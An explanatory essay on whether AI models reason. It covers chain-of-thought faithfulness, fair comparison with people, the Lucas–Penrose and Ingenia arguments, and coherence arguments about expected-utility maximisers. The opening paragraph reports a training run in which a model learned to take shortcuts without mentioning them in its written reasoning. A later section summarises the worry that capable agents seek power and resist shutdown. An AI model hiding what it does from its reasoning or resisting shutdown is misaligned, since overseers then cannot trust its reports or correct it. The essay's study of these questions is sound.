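A model's written steps may not accurately report what it did. Google's October 2026 report, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. According to the report, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The model had partly learned not to mention its shortcuts. Someone who reads only the steps can therefore miss what the model did. The result doesn't show that written steps are usually misleading, because in this case the training penalized the text itself.

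Another approach compares how much effort people and models need. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models tended to write more text on questions where people took longer to choose the best explanation. Longer questions take longer to read, but the link remained after the researchers removed the effect of length, and it was especially clear for GPT-OSS-120B. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports no general match of this kind in tasks with made-up words. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026), changing how much two related models could think did not change how closely their effort matched people's.

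Even a close match would be weak evidence of a shared method. A computer program and a person with a pencil both take longer to multiply longer numbers, but they may use quite different procedures. A match in quantity is also no evidence of whether the words are true.

Kempt and Lavie think that the steps a language model writes can count as reasoning even if they don't describe a hidden process. They define reasoning as solving problems or producing new information with one's own intellectual abilities, and argue that a system can do this by imitating how people think aloud. This is plausible in arithmetic, where a child who copies the procedure for adding two columns of figures and applies it correctly to new ones is adding, even if they barely understand why it works.

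This argument is convincing when each step affects the next, so that an error in the third line would spoil the tenth, but less so when the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote. One way to test this is to change a step and see whether the answer changes, which is more direct than asking whether the steps sound sensible.

### Comparing people and machines fairly

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Doing so affects the instructions, resources and standard that researchers use.

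The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), criticise the assumption that a model which fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, researchers can test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar by asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, or by checking whether it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. The first method also requires the model to understand the question and talk about grammar, so a model might fail the first test and pass the second.

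The syllogism experiments have a similar problem. In one condition, Poddar and colleagues told models to think step by step but respond with exactly one word, and accuracy didn't change significantly. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let models write the steps down, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 82% to 95%. Someone who saw only the first experiment might conclude that thinking step by step doesn't help models with logic.

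Resources matter just as much. GPT-OSS-120B solved 72% of the ARC puzzles at high effort, which is better than the average person, but 25% at low effort, which is much worse. A student who can reread the premises and think for a minute has an advantage over a model that must answer in one word. A model may also have an unfair advantage, such as having read hundreds of discussions of Wason's cards, which the people in the experiment were seeing for the first time.

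The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting a network to be nearly perfect before crediting it with a human-like grasp of grammar, while dismissing people's errors as slips. Researchers can excuse slips or count them, but they need to treat people and machines the same way. It would be equally unfair to credit a machine with understanding for an answer that we would attribute to good memory in a student.

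These precautions are enough to refute the claim that no language model reasons because language models fail logic tests. The students tested in 1983 showed a larger content effect than any of the ten models, so if changing an answer because of an argument's content proved that a system couldn't reason, it would prove the same about the students. The premise that models fail these tests is also out of date for the best models, some of which judge arguments about blargs and zimons in nearly the same way as arguments about familiar things.

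Some models may be unable to reason and only get answers right by luck, but failures alone can't show this, because people who can reason also make mistakes. Better evidence would be success that disappears when a familiar problem is changed in ways that don't affect its logic, provided that the system has had time to work and that people given the same instructions can solve the problems. Jev meets the first condition, but it had no chance to work through the problems in writing. Imperatrice and colleagues also didn't give their 30 new problems to people, so their study can't show whether a person would do better than 54%.

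## Two mathematical arguments that machines cannot match human reasoning

Experiments can only test machines that exist, so a low score doesn't show what later ones will do. Two mathematical arguments are meant to cover future machines too. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can do something no computer program can. More recently, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accepted in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that some program could behave as people do, but argued that machine learning could not find it in any realistic amount of time.

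### From Gödel's theorem to the human mind

Gödel's incompleteness theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. Gödel assigned a number to every statement and every proof, which turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. This let him construct, for any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "F has no proof of G".

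If F proved G, F could also prove by calculation that a proof of G exists, which amounts to proving that G is false. F would then contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it has no proof of G. Since G amounts to the claim that F has no such proof, G is then true.

Lucas and Penrose used this result to argue that people are not computers. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose a program F can produce every statement of arithmetic that a certain mathematician could ever prove, and no others.
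2. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, then G is true and F never produces it.
3. The mathematician knows that F is consistent.
4. She can therefore conclude that G is true.
5. So she can prove something that F never produces, which contradicts the first step.
6. F could have been any program, so no program matches her.

Adding G to F as a new axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged system has a Gödel statement of its own.

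Penrose concluded that the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate, and suggested looking for it in quantum physics. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) therefore classifies Penrose's argument as a claim that human-level ability is uncomputable, which is much stronger than saying it would take too long to compute or to learn. Guerzhoy adds that Penrose can still regard thinking as computation in some sense, though not the kind ordinary computers do.

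### Do people know that they are consistent?

Most critics reject the third step. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the basic objection in 1960, a year before Lucas published. The mathematician can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To get further than F, she has to know that F is consistent. A program that produced everything she could ever prove would probably be extremely long. If she saw it, she might not recognise it as a description of her own reasoning, let alone manage to check it for contradictions.

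The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that people could be machines without being able to tell which machines they are. Gödel was also more careful than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture he concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but did not think his theorem established it.

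Lucas answered that people must be basically consistent. An inconsistent system of classical logic would prove that 0 = 1, and people don't believe that. When they notice a contradiction, they treat it as a mistake and try to correct it. This is true, but a program can do the same. It can isolate a contradiction until it finds the cause, as Harman advised people to do, and so avoid concluding that 0 = 1.

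The history of logic also gives little support to the third step. Frege thought that the axioms of his system were laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 pointing out a contradiction. One axiom implied that there is a class of all classes that are not members of themselves. This class is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. Frege had worked on the system for years, and no one was better qualified to judge it.

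As in the preface paradox, someone who is 99.99% sure of each of 10,000 independent theorems should give only about a 37% chance that all of them are true. Some false beliefs, though not all, contradict the believer's other beliefs. Suppose she believes that a certain computation never stops, but it stops after a billion steps. Basic arithmetic is enough to prove that it stops, so her beliefs are inconsistent even if she never finds out. G is a claim of this type, because it amounts to saying that a search for a proof of G would never end.

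Penrose replied that such mistakes can be corrected, and that the argument concerns only what mathematicians would regard as beyond doubt after careful thought. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he also gave a new version that doesn't require anyone to examine F. Suppose I am F. I know that my methods lead only to truths, so F proves only truths, and so does F combined with the assumption that I am F. Call this larger system F′. I can conclude that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But I used only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove this statement, and Gödel showed that it can't. Therefore I am not F.

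This avoids Putnam's objection, since it only requires *supposing* that the mathematician is F. But it still relies on her knowing that her methods never lead to a falsehood. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that this assumption produces a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction need not come from assuming that she is a machine. Penrose answered that she needs to trust her methods only for claims that some computation never stops. That doesn't help much, because Gödel statements are claims of that kind.

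C.H. Whiteley gave a simpler illustration in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that other people are cleverer than Lucas, because each of them has a similar sentence of their own.

The logician Solomon Feferman also objected to the first step. In a 1995 review, he corrected several technical errors in Penrose's account of the logic, though Penrose thought the corrections left his main argument intact. More importantly, Feferman argued that mathematicians find proofs through analogies, hunches, and trial and error, rather than by working through the consequences of axioms. Even if some formal system could produce all their results, it wouldn't describe how they think.

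The Lucas–Penrose argument therefore fails as a proof, although its conclusion could still be true, since nobody has ruled out that the brain uses a process computers can't simulate. But the argument gives no good reason to think that it does, because it relies on a kind of self-knowledge that people don't seem to have.

### How an exact machine can draw a false conclusion

Feferman's point about mathematicians applies to computers too. A program doesn't have to work by listing the consequences of axioms. Alan Turing made this clear in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), when he answered the objection that machines can't make mistakes. He distinguished *errors of functioning*, in which a fault makes a machine do something it was not designed to do, from *errors of conclusion*, in which the machine works properly but outputs a false statement. For example, a machine that draws general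 conclusions from particular observations will sometimes be wrong, even if none of its parts fails.

Suppose a program looks for formulas that always give prime numbers. After 30 successes in a row it announces that a formula always works, and it withdraws the announcement if it later finds a failure. One formula it tries is

$n^2 + n + 41$

The first 30 values, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53, are all prime, so the program announces that the formula always gives primes. It keeps testing, and at $n = 40$ it gets 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so it withdraws the announcement. The circuits worked and the arithmetic was correct throughout. The program went wrong because it generalized from 30 successes, which is a reasonable way to guess but not a rule of logic.

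A logician could describe this program in a formal system and prove that, at a certain step, it announces that the formula always gives primes. That proof would not show that the announcement is true. The rules a machine runs on are therefore different from the reasoning it carries out. Similarly, a language model's hardware can do every multiplication as designed while the model writes that an invalid argument is valid.

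Gödel's theorem applies only to a consistent system whose consequences a program could list, which limits what it implies about machines. A program that guesses will sometimes make inconsistent claims, and if it also revises them, it may be impossible for any program to list the claims it ends up with. In 1965 Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold each studied programs that can change their answers. One such program could start by guessing that every computation runs forever, then run the computations and change its answer for any that stops. Its last answer about each computation is right. This doesn't conflict with Turing's proof that no method can decide which computations stop, because no method can determine which of the "runs forever" answers are final.

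Turing had drawn the same lesson in a 1947 lecture, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the mathematical results do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible. In 1950 he noted that people often give wrong answers too, and that nobody had proved that the human mind is free of the limits that apply to machines.

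Penrose considered machines that make mistakes and correct them. He imagined robots that starred the claims they regarded as beyond doubt, and argued that careful designers could remove any remaining errors from the starred claims. But Frege would presumably have starred all his axioms, which turned out to be inconsistent. Anyone who uses the starred claims in the Lucas–Penrose argument has to know that they are consistent, so the difficulty with the third step remains.

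A computer's circuits carry out Boole's algebra, but that doesn't mean a program can reach only the conclusions that its starting information implies. A program can guess, be wrong and revise its guess while every circuit follows the same exact rules. The claim that no computer can think as people do because computers do only logic confuses how the circuits work with what a program can conclude.

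### Finding a proof and checking one

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement that is easier to grasp. For every whole number $n$ from 1 upwards,

$\sigma(n) \leq H_n + e^{H_n} \ln H_n$

where $\sigma(n)$ is the sum of all the numbers that divide $n$, and $H_n$ is $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$. The numbers that divide 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. A computer can check any particular number in this way. But as the formula for primes shows, a long run of successes is not a proof.

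On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer that it proves both the original hypothesis and a generalisation of it, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Rubinstein also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

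Checking a proof like this is long but routine. The computer confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, which doesn't require understanding why the proof works. Dean and Naibo note that finding a proof, unlike checking one, typically involves a search with no fixed limit. If a proof takes 20 steps and there are 1,000 possible moves at each, there are $10^{60}$ possible sequences, far too many to try. If the searcher can narrow each choice to three promising moves, only about 3.5 billion remain.

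Some AI systems learn to make these choices by practising with a checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaProof, which trained on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean. For very hard problems, it also generated and trained on variants. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and another system solved a fourth. Together they scored as high as a silver medallist. Such a system can be very reliable even though the part that suggests steps is often wrong, because Lean accepts only valid steps.

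Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1992 Art Quaife named the Riemann hypothesis as a future target for theorem-proving programs. Dean and Naibo, who quote both forecasts, were much more doubtful in 2024. They thought programs could settle simple statements of a kind that a finite search can establish if they are true. The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about infinitely many numbers, so no search through examples could prove it. Their conclusion that finding proofs is hard in general still holds, but AI is no longer limited to that simple kind of statement.

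The proof shows that a machine can do a large part of the work in a major mathematical discovery, but not that Claude could have done this alone, since Alpöge guided the approach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so Claude did more than check or tidy up a finished human proof.

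This doesn't settle Penrose's question. Penrose could accept that a program can eventually find any theorem provable in a formal system by trying every possible proof. His argument concerns statements that the system can't prove. Lean's logic is a formal system, so if it is consistent, it has a Gödel statement that it can't prove. Lean's logic does prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the hypothesis isn't that statement.

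Mathematicians have no obvious advantage over machines with Lean's Gödel statement either. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory, with some strong axioms about very large sets added, is consistent. Someone who trusts those axioms can conclude that the Gödel statement is true. A language model can go through the same argument, and it has as much reason as a person to wonder whether the axioms are consistent. Penrose might answer that only the person *understands* the argument, but Gödel's theorem provides no way to test that.

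Even if Penrose were right that some truths are beyond every program, this would tell us little about which problems people will solve before machines do. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years before Claude helped to prove it.

### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues' argument relies on time instead of Gödel's theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI that behaves like people. She has a supply of examples, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and $n$ is the length of a situation. The examples come from a distribution $D$, which determines how likely each pair is. Her task is to find a program $A$, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that satisfies

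$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \geq \dfrac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$

Here $s$ is a situation drawn at random, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that people might show in $s$. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is the margin by which the program must beat that chance.

The standard is deliberately low. If there are eight possible behaviours and two are human-like, random picking succeeds 25% of the time. The program must beat that by a margin $\varepsilon(n)$, which can shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$. If that power is 2 and situations are 100 digits long, 25.01% is enough. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that can shrink in the same way. Her data contain no errors,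 she can use any existing or future learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

To show that the task is still intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with a more artificial problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone receives examples that pair a string of $n$ digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and has to say which of two situations they are in. Either a small, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. "Noticeably" means by more than

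$\dfrac{1}{2^{\,n^{1-\delta}}}$

where $\delta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If $\delta$ is ½ and $n$ is 100, this is about 0.1 of a percentage point, and it becomes tiny as $n$ grows.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these possibilities apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. Hardly anyone therefore expects a fast method to exist, even one that makes random choices.

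Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly by treating the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours, running the method several times, and testing each resulting program on new examples. If a perfect program exists, then on at least some runs the method is guaranteed to find a program that beats chance by a useful margin. If no program does noticeably better than chance, the method can't find one that does. The test results would therefore show, with high probability, which case is true. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the *Ingenia theorem*.

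They conclude that any AI produced in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may look human-like in casual tests but will behave very differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the problem by building language, planning and other abilities separately, because a quick way to build and join the parts would also be a fast method for the whole task.

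### Which examples does the theorem cover?

The proof is persuasive about the learning problem as they define it, but that problem is not limited to human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that in the proof, $D$ can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $D$ as the distribution of human behaviour, then show that no fast method can learn every such distribution. The difference is easier to see in symbols:

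- What the proof supports: $\forall M \; \exists D$ such that $M$ fails on $D$.
- What the conclusion needs: $\forall M$, $M$ fails on $D_{\text{human}}$.

Even if every fast learning method $M$ fails on some strange set of examples that no group of people would ever produce, some such method might still learn the distribution of human behaviour, $D_{\text{human}}$, well.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things that computers already do. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the standard task is to sort them into 1,000 categories. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet" doesn't change the mathematics, so learning to label the photographs should be intractable too. But in 2012 a neural network learned to include the right label among its first five guesses about 85% of the time. Guerzhoy's other example answers the objection that ImageNet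 might be an intractable task that engineers happened to solve. The proof would also apply to separating dark pictures from bright ones by their average brightness, which a program can easily learn to do.

Similarly, checking beliefs for contradictions is NP-hard in general, but this does not show that a particular set of beliefs is hard to check. To show that, one has to look at the set's structure.

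Human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess usually make legal moves, and people who write English rarely produce random strings of letters. A learning method can also have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. The network that learned ImageNet was built to detect the same small patterns, such as edges, in every part of a picture. This suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data.

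Children are perhaps the best example of this. They learn to talk and behave like the people around them within a few years, from far fewer examples than a language model uses. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a child's brain is a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. It works because evolution gave it the right biases. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that engineers don't know these biases and would have to search for them. That may be true, but the Ingenia theorem doesn't show that this search is intractable.

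A defender might instead argue that human behaviour includes almost every distribution, because a person with pen and paper can carry out any program. Guerzhoy considers this too. The program may be much easier to learn if the examples include what people write down along the way, but without those notes the task may become impossible for uninteresting reasons. For example, nobody can predict the messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so a machine's failure to predict them doesn't show that it lacks human-level reasoning.

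Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether machine learning can reproduce human behaviour. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original argument. In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They nonetheless repeated that scaling AI up to human-level cognition by training is intractable, and wrote that the sun will die out before machine learning produces such a system. The paper's main text doesn't address Guerzhoy's objection, and they don't seem to have answered it elsewhere.

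Much of their article doesn't depend on the theorem. They warn psychologists not to use AI systems in place of human participants or assume that a system which predicts behaviour also explains it. People could predict the tides from tables long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity causes them. In a news item from Radboud University, van Rooij adds that researchers can't treat AI as "a cheat code". This advice is sensible even if machine learning can produce human-level systems, since an AI could match human results by quite different methods.

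### Human-like and human-level

Kempt and Lavie overstate the Ingenia theorem by accepting it as a proof that computers can't recreate human cognition in practice. But they also point out that a machine can reason at a human level without reasoning in a human-like way, which would limit the theorem's importance even if Guerzhoy were wrong. Dr. Ingenia's program has to choose behaviours that people might show, so a system that solves a problem no person has solved may fail that test.

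The proof would still hold if $B_s$ were redefined as the set of *good* answers instead of human-like ones. But it would again cover every possible distribution of good answers, including ones with no pattern a learner could use. Mathematics, for example, has enough structure for AI systems to have learned a great deal of it.

Current language models also count against applying the theorem to human behaviour. A model picking at random from 100,000 word pieces would correctly guess the next piece of a human text once in 100,000 attempts. Language models do vastly better, even on texts thousands of pieces long. They still differ from people in many ways, and van Rooij and colleagues are right that careful tests often reveal differences that casual ones miss. But Dr. Ingenia only had to beat chance by a small margin, so such differences alone don't show that a model falls below her standard.

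Guerzhoy's 2026 paper raises a broader difficulty for the view that producing human-level minds is intractable by any physical process. Evolution is a physical process and it produced people, so either it was extraordinarily lucky or the task was not intractable. Luck can't be ruled out entirely, because if no minds had evolved on Earth, nobody would be here to ask the question. The argument also doesn't imply that engineers will succeed soon, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet to work with.

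The Ingenia theorem is an odd defence of the claim that no computer can think as people do, because van Rooij and colleagues assume that human thought is computation. On their view, people already have such a program in their heads. At most, they could show that engineers won't find it by training on examples. Anyone who holds that no program can think as people do has to reject that assumption, and probably has to look for evidence in the physics of the brain, as Penrose did.

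## Whether more capable AI must behave like an ideal rational agent

Lucas, Penrose and van Rooij's group all argued that machines will fall short of people in some way. Others predict that capable machines will instead avoid human inconsistency and always maximise expected utility. They also appeal to mathematics, and to the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences will keep losing things it wants.

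### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Write $X \succeq Y$ if an agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y, and $X \succ Y$ if it likes X more. The axioms are:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
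- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any Z and any probability $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, there are probabilities $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1 such that $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$.

Independence means that an agent who prefers one option to another still prefers it when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that the agent would refuse any chance of them, however small, no matter what it could gain. Someone who likes money but wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of death for any amount of it breaks this axiom.

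The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose an agent likes the beach best, then the mountains, then staying at home. Give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that, at some probability of the beach, the agent is indifferent between the mountains for certain and a gamble between the beach and home. If that probability is 70%, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. By independence, the agent can swap the mountains for that gamble inside any other lottery. So it should be indifferent between a 50% chance of the mountains and a 35% chance of the beach, with home as the alternative in both cases.

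In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people break independence. They prefer €1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The two pairs differ only in the outcome of an 89% chance that both options in each pair share, which is €1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. So no set of utilities fits both choices.

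### Losing by one's own standards

The theorem alone gives no reason to expect a machine to satisfy the axioms. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered one in a conference talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). He argued that if an agent does not behave as if it maximised expected utility, others can exploit it, taking its resources and giving it nothing it values in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, starting from circular preferences.

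For example, an agent might prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses these fruits to explain a *money pump*. The agent starts with an apple and pays a cent to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has the apple it started with and three cents less, and after a thousand rounds it has lost €30.

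This simple pump works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. Suppose the agent knows that it will get up to three offers, and that refusing one ends the series. It can foresee that once it holds the pear, it will pay for the apple. Accepting the pear therefore means ending up with the apple, and it prefers the quince it has. So it keeps the quince, having paid one cent for something it likes better than the apple. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps to exploit agents that look ahead.

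The forecast about AI generalises from cases like this. A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument is that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will follow dominated strategies in some situations, that advanced AI won't follow them, and that advanced AI will therefore maximise expected utility. Bales tests a version of this argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* and concludes that it fails.

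People who worry about AI risk often also expect an agent that maximises expected utility to seek power and resources, whatever its goals, and to resist attempts to shut it down.

### An egg and a wedding album

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) looked up the theorems that writers on AI had cited and argued that none supports the first step.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
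|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Agents that satisfy the four axioms maximise expected utility, and no others do | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Savage | Much the same, with probabilities worked out from the agent's preferences | Doesn't mention dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability expose an agent to certain loss | Puts no conditions on preferences |
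| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Covers neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy escapes domination only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it starts by assuming two of the axioms. Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the Completeness axiom, which rules out one of the two ways to have no preference. Someone offered either of two pots containing ten dollars is indifferent, and an extra dollar in one pot will make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make them prefer it. Thornley calls this second kind a *preferential gap*, and it is the kind that Completeness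 rules out. An agent with such a gap still has to do something when offered the two things, which is why Completeness can seem trivial.

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps too. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A− the egg with a dollar taken away. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A and can keep it or swap it for B. If it swaps, it can then keep B or swap it for A−. Both swaps are compatible with its preferences, but if the agent makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have had A. If it tosses a coin at each step, this happens a quarter of the time. Over ten separate rounds, it would be about 94% likely to lose a dollar at least once.

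The agent's preferences allow this loss but don't require it. Thornley proposes that the agent prevent it by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent keeps B, which is consistent with its preferences because it never preferred A− to B.

The policy never conflicts with what the agent wants, provided that the agent looks ahead, its strict preferences are transitive, and it knows in advance what it will be offered. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B, which it likes less than A, and C. The policy rules out B, which is a problem only if the agent likes C less than B. But then, by transitivity, it also likes C less than A, so everything it could get by continuing was worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

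The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy, in which the agent swaps only for something it strictly prefers. This also defeats Chang's pump, but it can make the agent miss a gain. If someone offers B for A, and would then offer the egg plus a dollar for B, the agent refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar.

### Gustafsson's defence and the replies to Thornley

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), thinks that a rational agent can't use its past in this way. On his view, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. When it holds B and someone offers A−, the fact that it once had A is irrelevant, so taking A− can't be irrational. But it is clearly irrational to give up A and end with A−, and Gustafsson holds that any irrational series of choices includes at least one irrational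 choice. The irrational choice must therefore have been swapping A for B. He uses this result to build a second pump, in which an agent with a gap has no rational way to avoid the loss.

Gustafsson's argument is about what rationality requires. To support the forecast about what advanced AI will do, he would have to show that such systems will ignore their own past choices. Thornley sees no reason to expect this, because remembering those choices protects the systems from money pumps without making them act against their preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

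Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Thornley's post that he could supply the missing axiom. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him money-pump it. Thornley answered that an agent following his policy would refuse the swap that completed the pump. Yudkowsky then compared the argument to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything, and asked for an example of a powerful agent that isn't coherent and isn't dominated. Another commenter described an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and bananas, and more of one of them. This agent has no exchange rate between apples and bananas, but if it follows Thornley's policy, it never trades its way down to a worse basket.

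Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, thought that Thornley was attacking a position hardly anyone held. He pointed out that a powerful AI could break the axioms over something trivial and be just as dangerous. This is a fair complaint about the post's title, but in making it Habryka concedes that the theorems don't settle how real systems will behave. He also wanted a realistic case of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. One suggestion was a system trained to do nothing when a situation is unlike its training, and another was one that learned its values from people and copied the gaps in those values.

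The best objection seems to be Charlie Steiner's. An agent that has turned down A for B must afterwards act as if it preferred B to A−. Each such choice fills in part of a gap in the agent's preferences, so after enough choices the agent will appear to have complete preferences. Thornley accepts this, but notes that it might take a very long time or never happen. The preferences the agent ends up with would also depend on which offers happened to come first.

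Thornley revised the policy because it could stop an agent from accepting a good trade. Suppose an agent turns down €50 for a gamble it prefers, and the gamble pays only €10. If someone then offers €49 for the €10, the original policy forbids the agent to accept, because the agent likes €49 less than the €50 it turned down. The revised policy applies only if the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since the earlier choice.

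Another commenter found a case where transitivity fails and the agent avoids domination but still behaves strangely. It prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C for free, it sometimes takes C. But if taking C will give it the chance to pay a penny to upgrade to B, and another to upgrade to A, it can foresee paying both pennies. It therefore takes A immediately, and would even pay one penny to do so, which means it would pay to avoid having more options. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, and has since become less sure that we can assume an AI will know its future offers. So the argument for transitivity may be stronger than the argument for completeness.

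A year later, Thornley and others returned to the dispute in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*. Thornley wrote that nobody had found a theorem that fills the gap. Another contributor, more sympathetic to the forecast, agreed that the classic theorems don't show that powerful agents maximise expected utility, because none of them defines a powerful agent. The same contributor knew of no theorems about agents that are only *approximately* coherent, which is a serious omission because no real system will satisfy the axioms exactly.

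Thornley's objection has a practical use. An AI with complete preferences will usually prefer either that people press its off switch or that they don't. Thornley proposes training AI systems to have certain gaps in their preferences, so that they have no reason to cause or prevent shutdown.

### A creature that only twitches

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that even if advanced AI must maximise expected utility, we can infer nothing from this about how it will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the point with a creature that twitches on the ground. If we assign a utility of 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to everything else, the creature maximises expected utility perfectly. A situation here includes the whole history of the world so far.

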